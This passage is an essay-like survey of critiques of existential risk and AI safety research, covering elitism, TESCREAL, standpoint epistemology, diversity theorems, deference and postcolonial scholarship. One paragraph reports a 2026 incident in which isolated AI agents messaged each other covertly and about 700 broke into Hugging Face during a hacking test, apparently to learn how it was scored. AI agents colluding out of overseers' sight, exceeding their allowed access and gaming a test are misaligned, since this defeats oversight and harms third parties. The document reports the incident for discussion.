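Another reader questioned whether a research field should represent everyone's morality. Most people care little about the very long-run future, while longtermists care a great deal. Each group might therefore do best by its own standards if longtermists were over-represented in existential risk research and others led the many fields that longtermists neglect. The same reader thought it odd to call longtermists undemocratic when future people, who may far outnumber us, have no vote.

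This works well for research that stays in journals. A third participant objected that it fails when researchers recommend policies that everyone must live under, such as worldwide surveillance. The defender answered that democratic policymaking brings in many other interests, so a small field cannot dictate policy on its own. That is often true of legislation but less true of an AI company's internal safety rules, which a few specialists can write without consulting anyone outside.

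### An elite, and what it might do with a crisis

Cremer and Kemp call the field elitist in two senses. The first comes from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who defines an elite as a group that holds decision-making power and that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. The second is the everyday sense of a small class with money and influence, which they saw in the field's few elite centres and its billionaire donors.

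On Landemore's definition, most expert groups would qualify if they had power, so the charge depends on whether existential risk researchers have any. Cremer and Kemp point out that the UN Secretary-General had mentioned existential risks in a report, that Boris Johnson had referred to Ord while he was prime minister, and that a London think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, was passing researchers' advice to the British government. These examples show influence rather than the power to decide, but Cremer and Kemp worry more about influence over a frightened government, which can matter a great deal.

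Cremer and Kemp fear what they call the Stomp Reflex, in which governments use an emergency to gather powers and then keep them. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the threat of a sudden nuclear war led it to give the president sole authority to launch its weapons. If the emergency is human extinction, the measures could be extreme. Cremer and Kemp cite a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considers a "vulnerable world", where sooner or later somebody invents a technology that destroys civilisation by default. One way to survive there would be to have everyone wear cameras and microphones while officers monitor the feeds, ready to intervene.

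Several forum readers called this unfair to Bostrom. He had presented the vulnerable world as a hypothesis, said he did not know whether it was true, and discussed at some length how a despot could abuse such surveillance. Cremer replied that Bostrom's intentions mattered less than how people in power would read him, since he had published in a policy journal and included a box headed "Policy Implications". Both points have merit, but the chapter's statement that Bostrom "argues for the need for" such surveillance omits that the need depends on an unproven hypothesis.

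Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, extend the worry beyond Bostrom. They draw on securitisation theory, which international relations scholars in Copenhagen developed to explain how an issue leaves ordinary politics. Under this theory, someone declares an existential threat to something valued, usually the nation, and if the audience accepts the claim, exceptional measures become legitimate. In 2020, the security scholar Nathan Sears proposed applying the same logic to the survival of humanity, but Hobson and Corry doubt that it transfers so easily.

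Hobson and Corry are concerned about who gets to speak for humanity. Europeans once grouped some peoples with nature, as "savages", and talk of a single humanity can also hide that some people produce most of the danger while others are more exposed to it. They also argue that a risk is vaguer than a threat. An army at the border is a threat, and the emergency ends when it leaves. A risk is only a condition under which harm might happen, so precautions against it can spread without any natural end. Finally, they point out that the language of security developed around sovereign states. Applying it to the whole planet may carry over the assumption of a sovereign, and could produce a "global security elite" that acts within the existing international hierarchy and calls its own interests those of humanity.

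Their argument is conceptual and only a few pages long, and it includes no case in which anyone used the risk of extinction from AI to seize power. Governments have so far responded mostly with institutes and scientific panels, which fall far short of emergency rule. Still, the argument gives historians of empire something specific to contribute, because they have studied what rulers did in the name of civilisation.

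### Tracing the ideas to eugenics

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres (2024) make a harsher argument about the same ideas. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, Beard's co-author on the history of the field, is a former longtermist. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and become new kinds of mind. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalism here means the community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better.

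Jaiswal (2025) explains, in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that the genealogy distinguishes two waves of eugenics and connects them to AI through transhumanism. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Later eugenicists hoped to improve it through genetic engineering and other technology. Julian Huxley, a biologist who led the British Eugenics Society, gave transhumanism its modern name. Globaia's guide to the paper dates the word to 1957 and the organised movement to the late 1980s. Transhumanists then helped shape the other movements, whose members now fund and build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most things a person can.

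Gebru and Torres conclude that the racism, ableism and class prejudice of the eugenicists are still widespread among people trying to build AGI. They also argue that companies use talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity to avoid responsibility for harm they cause now. They urge researchers to give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test properly.

The obvious objection is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Karl Pearson was a committed eugenicist, but the correlation coefficient he developed works well. The fear that machines will pursue the wrong goals also has more than one origin. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned of it in 1960, before most of the TESCREAL movements existed.

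Origins can still matter in two ways. If people believe something only because their teachers did, learning about the teachers is a reason to look at the evidence again. An old prejudice may also survive in current work, for instance in a measure of intelligence that ranks human groups. Gebru and Torres do claim that the old attitudes survive, but that claim needs evidence about people working today, and Huxley's career is not such evidence. Even if they are right about the people building AGI, it would not follow that AGI is easy to control.

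Ozy Brennan replied with *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the label picks out something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cost lives, but both assume that human minds are nothing special and that AI will largely determine the future. In a Truthdig series, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres likewise traced AI's boosters and its "doomers" to a common origin. Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share a few premises as if they shared a creed, when many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

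Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Ord put the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. A longtermist who thought no risk was greater than climate change would have to consider temporarily banning aeroplanes. Longtermists don't call for a ban because they think AI is more likely to kill us, and Torres disagrees with them about that. Brennan concludes that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". This is too strong because, as the malaria example showed, values decide what to do about very small risks. But it is roughly right for people who think the danger from AI is large and close, as most people who spend their careers on it do.

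### How the field received the critique

When the 2021 paper came out, Cremer described its history in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. The published text was version 28. More than twenty people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. She wrote that she and Kemp had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over it. Many effective altruists had argued with them helpfully, but others accused them of bad intentions, and some tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Cremer said senior scholars had told them in private that they might lose grants from Open Philanthropy and similar donors if they criticised central figures. She said she didn't know whether the fear was justified.

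The donors replied in the same discussion. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, apologised for what had happened and offered to help fund critical work. Another grantmaker promised the paper would not count against its authors. Someone from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had given the warning "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, said he was interested in paying for critiques.

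These replies are good evidence that the donors did not want to punish critics, at least in public. They do less to prevent self-censorship, which depends on what people think donors will do. One commenter in the same discussion stayed anonymous because they believed open disagreement would end their chances of a job in the movement. However, Cremer's account names nobody, and neither she nor Kemp reported losing a grant. Her account does show that some well-placed people were afraid, as one might expect in a field with very few large funders.

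Some of the resistance may have had better motives. In the most prominent critical comment, a forum user called the paper poorly argued, chiefly because it covered so much and passed over obvious counterarguments. The user's example was "differential technological development", Bostrom's proposal to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp find it unclear why this should be easier than a ban, and the user could not believe that none of twenty reviewers had offered a reason. Cremer replied that they had meant to list open questions, and that no one asked the field's standard texts to meet every objection. She also said that both authors were longtermists, "probs just not the techno utopian kind". A later commenter claimed that Torres had co-authored an early draft, which might explain why some reviewers took it as an attack. Another user denied that Torres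 was a co-author.

Part of the critique looked better after Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022. Cremer had also called for whistleblower protection and less reliance on a few rich donors. Posting as CarlaZoeC, she later noted that MacAskill now thought he had been wrong to give such measures low priority, and complained that it had taken the collapse for him to say so.

### Calls to slow AI down

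Another part of the critique has aged badly. Cremer and Kemp complained that existential risk scholars treated AI as perhaps the greatest danger but would not advise anyone to stop building it. They noted that Ord recommended research on safe AGI instead of delay, though he accepted that delay could reduce the risk. They suggested that these scholars might believe nobody can stop a technology, which a 1976 treaty against using the weather as a weapon seemed to disprove, or that they might want the technology too much. Bostrom had written that "without technology, our chances of avoiding existential risk would therefore be nil", which follows directly from defining the failure to develop as a catastrophe.

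In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Yudkowsky called for an indefinite halt. Both calls came from the core of the founding group, yet the 2024 version of the chapter still asks why "we rarely" consider how to stop dangerous developments. The idea has since spread to AI companies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for coordinating the speed of development, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Torres, from the opposite camp, supports a possibly permanent moratorium, as Brennan notes.

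A person can hold techno-utopian beliefs and still want to build AI slowly. If the future is worth 10³⁸ lives a century, waiting fifty years to make AI safer loses very little by comparison. But those beliefs do rule out waiting for ever, and on Bostrom's definition a permanent ban could be an existential catastrophe. A transhumanist who wants a pause hopes to build superintelligence later, while Torres may hope that nobody ever does. Both can sign the same petition today, but they would disagree about when to end the pause.

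Cremer and Kemp also objected that AI ranked above better-documented dangers such as climate change because its risks were so speculative. Researchers could always imagine a way for some future machine to kill everyone. Some of what was then speculative has since been observed. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, examined an incident from July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. The incident is worrying whatever one believes about posthumans. But a break-in falls far short of human extinction, and the case that AI could go that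 far still depends on argument, as it did in 2021.

The field's founders and their students are no longer the only people raising the concern about AI, as recent conference papers and the makeup of the UN's panel show. An explanation based on the beliefs of a few transhumanists would also have to account for why so many others now share that concern. The founders' influence is easier to see in the field's vocabulary, which includes a definition of catastrophe that could apply even to a billion years of peace.

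## Would a more varied group judge risk better?

It is hard for people in a field to question a definition they all use. Critics think AI risk researchers' other assumptions are also hard for them to question, and that a more varied group would make fewer mistakes. But failing to ask the right question is a different mistake from asking it and misjudging the answer, and variety may help more with one than the other.

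### Assumptions that everyone shares

Standpoint theory is the view that social position affects what people can know, and that people in marginalised positions can learn things that others miss. Its proponents usually trace it to Hegel, who thought the slave's life revealed more about slavery than the master's did, and to Marx and his followers, who made a similar argument about factory workers. Feminist scholars took it up in the 1970s. *Standpoint Theory, in Science* (Wylie and Sismondo, 2015) describes the theory's distinctive idea as the "inversion" thesis, which is that people dismissed as knowers may understand social relations better than those who dismiss them.

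The sociologist Dorothy Smith gave the example of a professor who can spend his day on abstract ideas because his wife cooks, cleans and looks after the children. The better she does this work, the less he notices that it is work, and he may come to think of it as simply what women do. If he is a sociologist, he is unlikely to ask why society gives these tasks to women or how the economy depends on them, though these questions come up immediately for anyone who starts from her day.

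In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, the philosopher Sandra Harding (1993) explains why ordinary scientific method doesn't correct this kind of blindness. If one laboratory hopes a drug works and another hopes it fails, repeating the experiment will probably expose the bias, because their results will differ. If every laboratory has the same hope, no such difference will reveal it. Scientists therefore have good procedures for removing values on which they differ, but none for detecting values they all share. Their methods also apply mostly to testing hypotheses, after somebody has chosen the problem and defined the main concepts.

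Harding's remedy is "strong objectivity", under which researchers should study their own community as critically as they study their data, and should begin from the lives of people whom that community has marginalised. Researchers do not have to be marginalised themselves to begin there, since Hegel was not a slave and Marx did not work in a factory. Harding says the problems and the research agenda come from marginalised lives, but the answers may lie elsewhere, for example in what policymakers do. Starting from those lives does not guarantee a good result.

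Most standpoint theorists now say that people have to earn a standpoint by working with others to understand how oppression operates. This avoids claiming that all women, say, have the same experience, but it makes the role of marginalisation less clear. If anyone can earn a standpoint, a field could apparently have its current researchers read about oppression instead of hiring a more varied group. Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, answer that marginalised people are more likely to notice oppression, because it happens to them and they have more reason to think about it. *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood* likewise separates the advantages of a social location from the better knowledge that a standpoint can produce. An AI researcher in California could therefore learn what a historian of empire knows, but a field can't count on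 its engineers happening to read such history.

Harding's evidence comes from biology and the social sciences, where feminist researchers found sexist assumptions that earlier scientists had missed, such as the idea that only "Man the Hunter" had made important contributions to early human history. She extends her argument to physics, arguing that scientists always approach nature with concepts from their own society. That may be true, but it doesn't show that physicists have measured the electron's mass incorrectly. In AI risk research, her theory has most to offer on questions about people, such as which governments might use AI to entrench themselves and who would be able to resist. It gives much less reason to think that a marginalised researcher would better predict whether a training method produces a deceptive model.

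In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Helen Longino, another philosopher of science, made a different case for variety. She argued that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. A chipped stone, for example, fits two accounts of what drove human evolution. Archaeologists who assume it was men's hunting will see a hunting tool, while those who assume it was women's gathering may see a tool for preparing plants.

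AI safety researchers can draw different conclusions from the same evidence because they start from different assumptions. Suppose a model behaves well in every test. A researcher who assumes that models have no hidden aims will take this as good evidence that the model is safe, while one who assumes that a capable model with bad aims would hide them will take it as very weak evidence. More good behaviour in the same tests won't resolve their disagreement. Somebody has to state the assumption and think of a test on which the two researchers would expect different results, and a person who doesn't share the assumption is more likely to do so.

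Longino argues that objectivity depends on how a community handles criticism. The community needs public venues for criticism, members who change their minds in response, some shared standards, and enough equality that nobody's status shields them from challenge. The AI Alignment Forum has a mixed record by these criteria. Its members criticise each other quickly and in detail, but they decide who may join.

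The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* notes that Harding's and Longino's traditions have converged over time. The two traditions still support different recruitment policies. Longino's argument is an equally good reason to invite a postcolonial historian, a machine-learning engineer who dismisses concerns about AI risk, or a Chinese arms-control negotiator. A case for inviting the historian first must either add Harding's claim that some starting points are better than others or identify something relevant that the historian knows.

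### Averaging different mistakes

A piece of algebra often appears in arguments for diversity. The social scientist Scott Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem. Several people estimate a quantity, and the group's answer is the mean of their estimates. Then:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates

The proof splits each person's error into their distance from the group's mean and the mean's distance from the truth. Squaring the sum of these distances gives their two squares and a cross term. The cross terms average to zero across the group because the positive and negative distances from the mean cancel. The average squared error therefore equals the variance plus the squared error of the mean, and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the theorem.

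Suppose the true value is 20, and compare three groups of three people:

| Estimates | Mean | Average squared individual error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 32, 34 | 32 | 146.7 | 2.7 | 144 |
| 8, 28, 36 | 24 | 154.7 | 138.7 | 16 |
| 30, 32, 70 | 44 | 914.7 | 338.7 | 576 |

The people who guessed 8, 28 and 36 are on average slightly less accurate than those who guessed 30, 32 and 34. Yet their mean misses by only 4, while the other group's misses by 12, because one of them guessed too low and partly cancelled the others' mistakes. Advocates of diversity like this result. But in the last row, replacing the 34 with a 70 makes its group far more varied, and the newcomer is so inaccurate that the group's mean now misses by 24.

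The theorem is an identity, so it holds for any set of numbers and cannot be evidence that a particular group judges well. More variety helps if average accuracy stays about the same, but people who argue over whom to include disagree about whether it would. Variety in the theorem also means the spread of the guesses, not demographic variety. Three Oxford philosophers might guess 8, 28 and 36, while three people from different continents who all took the same online course on AI risk might guess 30, 32 and 34.

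A further problem with existential risk is that nobody knows the true value. We can check a weather forecaster who says "30 per cent chance of rain" by counting how often it rained on a few hundred such days. Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts. We can calculate how much people's estimates vary, but we can't tell whether a newcomer's unusual estimate moves the group closer to the true value or further from it.

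The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, including specialists in particular risks and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. The tournament had the variety of opinion that critics ask for, but it could not establish which group was closer to the truth.

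Squared error also works poorly for tiny probabilities. Estimates of one in a thousand and one in a million differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the gap barely affects the score, though it could decide whether an expensive precaution is worth taking.

Page and the economist Lu Hong published a better-known result in 2004, this time about solving problems. In their computer model, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value of up to 100, and the aim is to find a high one. Each problem solver has a rule of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, for example 2, 7 and 11. The solver looks that many points ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps leads to one. There are 12 × 11 × 10, or 1,320, such rules.

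Hong and Page ranked the rules by how well each did alone. They then compared a team of the ten best rules with a team of ten picked at random. The rules in each team took turns, each starting where the last had stopped. The random team reached an average value of about 94.5, and the team of the best rules reached about 92.6. The best rules resembled one another, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

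Hong and Page also offered a general theorem, but the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2014 that its assumptions all but contain its conclusion. They assume that no single solver always finds the best point, and that whenever one solver is stuck, another in the pool can do better. A large enough random team will include solvers who can improve on the point where another is stuck. The team of "the best", in the limiting case, consists of copies of one solver, who sometimes gets stuck. Thompson also thought it a misuse of mathematics to draw conclusions about human beings from this work.

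Daniel Kuehn defended Hong and Page against Thompson's criticism in the journal *Critical Review* in 2017. Daniel Singer, a philosopher, went back to the simulation and showed in 2019 that the variety of the rules, not merely the random selection, explained the random team's success. In the same year, Patrick Grim and colleagues, including Singer, found that the team of the best often wins when neighbouring points have similar values, so that a rule which works in one place also works nearby. Variety therefore helps most where past success is a poor guide to the next problem. That may be truer of forecasting how societies will react to advanced AI than of debugging a training run.

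In the model, all the solvers can also recognize a better point when one of them finds it. AI risk researchers, however, often disagree about whether a proposal is an improvement.

### Does identity change how people judge risk?

Recruiting by demographics will vary a group's estimates only if people of different backgrounds judge risks differently, as they do for some risks. In 1994, James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz published a telephone survey in which about 1,500 Americans rated 25 health hazards. White men consistently rated the risks lower than white women and non-white men and women did, a pattern psychologists call the white male effect.

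Most of the gap, however, came from the roughly 30 per cent of white men who gave very low ratings; the rest rated risks much as other respondents did. The low raters were richer, better educated and more conservative than the other respondents, and they trusted institutions and experts more. In a 2007 follow-up survey of about 1,800 Americans, Dan Kahan and colleagues found that the effect came mainly from white men with hierarchical and individualistic values. They suggested that people play down a danger when admitting it would threaten activities their standing depends on.

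This fits poorly with the complaint about AI risk research. If being white and male made people complacent, a field made up largely of white men would not be so worried about AI. Selection probably explains much of the worry, since people who don't fear AI have little reason to spend a career on its dangers. Politics may explain some of the rest. The men who rated risks very low were conservatives who trusted the authorities, whereas 70 per cent of the effective altruists in a Rethink Priorities survey placed themselves on the left.

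We can't tell from the white male effect which way the field is biased. If the effect extends to AI, recruiting more women and non-white researchers might make the field more alarmed, contrary to what critics who think the field exaggerates catastrophic risk would expect. The surveys also measured only how worried people were, not whose level of worry better matched the real danger.

Two datasets from Google researchers and their collaborators come closer to AI safety work. In 2023, Lora Aroyo and colleagues released DICES, a set of 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. A pool of 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 of the conversations, giving each one 60 to 70 ratings. Another 123 raters in the United States judged the other 350. Safety datasets often have only a handful of ratings per item, which can hide disagreement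 between groups.

Christopher Homan and colleagues analysed the judgements of 252 of these people. Ethnicity and gender affected ratings most in combination, with especially strong effects among South Asian and East Asian women. Comparing raters only by gender or only by ethnicity would have missed part of this pattern. Raters in every ethnic group responded to how harmful a conversation was, but Indigenous and South Asian raters were particularly sensitive to it.

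DIVE, which Charvi Rastogi and colleagues published in 2025, does something similar for AI-generated pictures. About 630 people judged roughly 1,000 images and the prompts that produced them. The researchers balanced the raters across 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity, with about 21 people in each. The groups differed in how severe they thought the harm was, and the differences depended on the type of harm. The full pool also disagreed with expert raters whom the researchers had trained on a set of safety policies. The figure for any single group is uncertain because the groups are small, but the comparison with the experts uses the whole pool.

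These are good designs for showing that demographics matter, because people from different groups judged the same material, but they cover only one kind of judgement. If most of the people a picture depicts find it demeaning, that is a large part of what makes it demeaning, so their reactions are evidence nobody else can give. A rater's age or ethnicity provides no comparable evidence about whether a model would copy itself to another server. The makeup of a rating pool clearly matters when a company decides what its chatbot should refuse to say, as does the choice of test languages, but the datasets don't show whether it matters for estimates of catastrophe.

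### Taking someone's word for it

If a field brings in people from marginalised groups, its existing members have to decide how much to defer to them. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò describes a call in which Helen, a freelance journalist, offered him a story she had dropped because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". Táíwò is Black, but he is also a philosophy professor, and he had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. If he had, he writes, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone.

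Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but objects to the habit of deferring to whoever in the room belongs to the relevant group. People reach positions of influence through a long series of filters, which make them unlike those they are then asked to represent. Since 1965, American immigration law has favoured skilled workers such as his parents, whose children tend to do well at school and go on to university. He contrasts the roughly 112,000 Nigerian-Americans who hold advanced degrees with the 82 million Nigerians living on less than a dollar a day. AI safety fellowships have filters too. A graduate from Lagos who speaks fluent English, can get a visa and already reads the Alignment Forum may be an excellent researcher, but she is not typical of Nigerians. Táíwò calls the larger danger elite capture, in which a group's best-placed members take control of what was meant for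 the whole group.

He prefers to build new institutions and gives Flint, Michigan, as his example. In 2014 the city began taking its water from the Flint River, and within a month residents were complaining about the water's colour and smell. The state's environmental department, which had fifty trained scientists, said the water was safe. It later left two contaminated samples out of a report, which kept the reported lead levels within the legal limit. Residents collected their own samples and recruited scientists who had the laboratories to show that the report was false.

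Flint fits Harding's account well, because the residents knew which question to ask and laboratory scientists answered it. It also counts against relying on shared identity, because the emergency manager who oversaw the switch was Black, like many of the people who drank the water.

Pearlman and Williams argue in *Why You Ought to Defer* that when members of a marginalised group speak about their own experience of marginalisation, outsiders should believe them unless there is a good reason not to. In their main example, a non-binary person tells a restaurant owner that a sign showing mermaids or aliens on an all-gender toilet is harmful. On their view, the owner should believe this because the speaker knows more about the matter and dismissing the claim would be disrespectful. They add that an owner who isn't convinced should usually take the sign down anyway, since acting on what someone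 says doesn't require believing it.

They reply to Táíwò that deferring to a person doesn't mean treating that person as typical. A listener can believe a well-off Black colleague about the discrimination she faced at work without assuming that poorer Black people have had the same experience, and should seek out their accounts too. If equally trustworthy speakers contradict each other, the listener should normally suspend judgement. They concede that their account doesn't address how people gain access to the discussion, which was Táíwò's main concern, so the two positions are more compatible than they first appear.

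The duty also covers little of what AI risk researchers argue about. A woman in Nairobi who used to label violent material for an AI company is an authority on what the job was like, and Pearlman and Williams argue that researchers should believe her about it. Their argument gives no reason to defer to her, or to a labeller in Ohio, on the probability that AI will escape human control.

Even on the subjects it does cover, Tilton and Toole think deference is the wrong response. A person who defers stops asking questions, so the restaurant owner takes down the sign but can't explain why, and may not recognise a similar mistake. Tilton and Toole would instead give the testimony of marginalised people "special weight" and treat a surprising claim as a reason to investigate. In *That's Above My Paygrade*, Tilton (2024) goes further and argues that believing dominant groups cannot understand oppression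 gives them an excuse for ignorance and silence.

Special weight looks like the better rule for a research field, where people need to know the reasons for a finding to build on it. But demanding the reasons too early has a drawback, as Chamberlain (2024) shows in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*. While he was teaching philosophy in an English prison, a man there told him it was a real injustice that he had not been offered a boiled egg in several years. Chamberlain would not have guessed that such a small thing could matter so much, but he believed him. He argues that philosophers should begin by trusting such claims and then examine them in long discussions with the people who made them. A single consultation with an affected community would be much too little for this.

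### Which differences count

Some of the most specific arguments for including more kinds of people concern disability. *We Have to Include Everyone* (Wells-Jensen and Beard, 2023) begins with a school drama class that Sheri Wells-Jensen, who is blind, once visited. The pupils improvised scenes in which a fire broke out while they were in a living room with a blind companion. In every scene, somebody rescued the blind person. But lights often fail in a fire and smoke makes it hard to see, so someone used to moving about without sight might be the best person to lead the others out.

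This example works because it names a skill and a situation in which most people lack it. The chapter's argument about forecasting is more speculative. Good forecasters tend to be open-minded and to accept the role of chance, and Wells-Jensen and Beard expect to find these traits in people who have had to adapt to a world built for others. They know of no research that has tested this. They also cite an informal survey that found unusually high rates of autism, ADHD, depression and anxiety among readers of a blog popular in the field. If existential risk researchers resemble those readers, the field may already be varied in a way that counts of sex and nationality don't measure.

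Wells-Jensen and Beard also suggest that prisoners, or people living through wars fought with autonomous weapons, may understand the downsides of AI better than technical experts. That is plausible for surveillance and weapons that already exist. It is harder to see how such experience would help anyone predict the behaviour of a system no one has built.

After a workshop run jointly by the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in May 2023, Beard and 17 others signed a broader appeal, the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman and colleagues, 2023). They acknowledged that the field was not yet pluralistic enough and committed themselves to changing that. They argued that evidence about existential risk is so sparse that several starting assumptions may be equally reasonable, so the field should not rely on only one. They also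 argued that disagreement can lead to ideas nobody would have reached alone. They wanted the wider community, not just a few funders, to decide which approaches to support.

The signatories acknowledged that pluralism would take time and money, that influential people would have to give up some power, and that the field would have more conflicts and agree on priorities more slowly. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years may find slower agreement too great a drawback, while someone who thinks the field has settled on the wrong priorities will see it as a benefit.

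Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum were less impressed. One asked the signatories to list which views deserved more attention and which should stay under-represented. Another said that if differences were a strength, the field should want more Trump supporters and more people who would like China to invade Taiwan. This reader thought the signatories actually wanted diversity of identity and more left-wing environmentalism. Gideon Futerman, the statement's principal author, rejected this as a false accusation of bad faith and said the signatories were calling for a plurality of methods.

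The accusation was unfair, because the group included people with quite different views, but it raised a good question. AE Studio found only four conservatives among about 125 alignment researchers. If the field lacks people who start from different assumptions, conservatives are among the scarcest, and an argument from variety alone gives no reason to recruit an anthropologist before a conservative. Another commenter, who knew the Cambridge centre well, pointed out that some unorthodox groups are much louder than others and can crowd out the quieter ones, so a field could become more open and still hear mainly from its most assertive critics.

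The signatories call for more people from outside the United States and northern Europe, but half of them gave a British university as their affiliation. They also want to see more science and technology studies, political science, peace and conflict studies, archaeology, anthropology and sociology. They ask for openness to non-Western ethics and cite an article on white visions of the apocalypse, but they do not include postcolonial studies in their list of disciplines.

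## What postcolonial and decolonial scholars say about AI

The best-known works of postcolonial and decolonial scholarship are about empires, literature, labour and race. Most predate modern AI, so later writers have had to work out how the ideas apply to it. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) does this in the most detail. The paper is easier to follow with some knowledge of four thinkers whose ideas come up repeatedly in this debate.

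### Four ideas about empire and knowledge

Edward Said, a Palestinian-American literary scholar, published *Orientalism* in 1978. In a passage reproduced on The Victorian Web, he describes Orientalism as an institution for dealing with "the Orient" by describing, teaching, settling and ruling it. One of his examples is a 1910 speech in which Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, defended the British occupation of Egypt. Balfour told the House of Commons that Britain knew Egypt's civilisation better than it knew any other country's, and that the peoples of the East had never governed themselves. He treated this knowledge as a qualification to rule, so what Egyptians thought about British rule hardly counted.

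Said argues that experts partly construct the people they study, and that the resulting picture then helps someone govern those people. In AI research, the equivalent would be a risk assessment that mentions African countries only as places with weak institutions, and whose authors consulted nobody there. Reading the assessments would show how common this is. German scholars are an awkward exception to Said's claim, because they led much of nineteenth-century Oriental studies though Germany had no empire in the Middle East. Said admitted that he had largely left them out.

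Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak's essay "Can the Subaltern Speak?" (1988) is about who can be heard. A subaltern, roughly, is someone so far from power that no institution registers what she says. Spivak's main example is Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a young woman who killed herself in Calcutta in 1926 after failing to carry out an assassination for a group fighting for Indian independence. She waited until she was menstruating so that nobody could attribute her death to an illicit pregnancy. Yet when Spivak asked Bhaduri's nieces about the death decades later, they attributed it to illicit love.

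Spivak concluded that the subaltern cannot speak. In *A Critique of Postcolonial Reason* (1999), she called this "an inadvisable remark" and noted that Bhaduri, who was middle class, was not a true subaltern. Her more modest point still holds, that even a carefully planned message can fail if the people who receive it already have an explanation. According to Bhambra's *Postcolonial and decolonial dialogues* (2014), Spivak also criticised European philosophers who claimed to let the oppressed speak for themselves but ignored their own privileged position. If an AI company surveys people in forty countries about what its chatbot should value, its staff still write the questions and decide what the answers mean.

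The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano gave decolonial thought its central term, coloniality, for the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. He argued that the conquest of the Americas produced a racial ranking that also determined who did which work. Europeans could earn wages, while Indigenous people became serfs and Africans became slaves. When the colonies won independence, their new rulers kept much of the ranking. Quijano found that colonial patterns persisted in knowledge too. As Bhambra explains, he thought Europeans had come to believe that they had developed their way of reasoning alone, and had lost sight of the colonial order that supported it.

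Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican novelist and theorist, argues that the modern West treats one kind of person, whom she calls "Man", as the human being in general. As *Whose Safety?* summarises her argument, Man is white and bourgeois. Western thinkers defined him by his reason, and they defined reason partly by contrast with Black and Indigenous people, whom they ranked as less than fully human. In an open letter in the 1990s, Wynter gave the example of officials in the Los Angeles justice system, who had recently used the abbreviation "N.H.I.", for "no humans involved", in cases that concerned the rights of jobless young Black men. Applying her argument to AI risk means asking whose losses researchers have in mind when they write about harm to humanity.

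### Two traditions that disagree

Said and Spivak belong to the postcolonial tradition and Quijano to the decolonial one. Wynter's work grew out of Caribbean and Black studies, though decolonial writers often claim her. Bhambra finds that the two traditions differ in place, period and discipline. Postcolonial scholars came mostly from the Middle East and South Asia, concentrated on the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and tended to study culture. Decolonial scholars came mostly from South America and began their analysis with the European invasions of the late fifteenth century. They drew more on sociology and theories of why some countries remain poor.

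Some of them also object to postcolonial theory. Walter Mignolo, an Argentine scholar who developed Quijano's ideas, calls for "delinking" from Western thought, which means changing the concepts people argue with as well as the history they tell. He and his allies complain that postcolonial theorists rely on French philosophers such as Michel Foucault and rarely work outside universities. Colpani, Mascat and Smiet (2022), in *Postcolonial responses to decolonial interventions*, think postcolonial scholars have been too polite about this criticism. They point out that decolonial writers first justified their separate approach by saying that Latin America was different, but then applied it to Africa, South Asia and eastern Europe. They think the remaining disagreement is about theory rather than geography.

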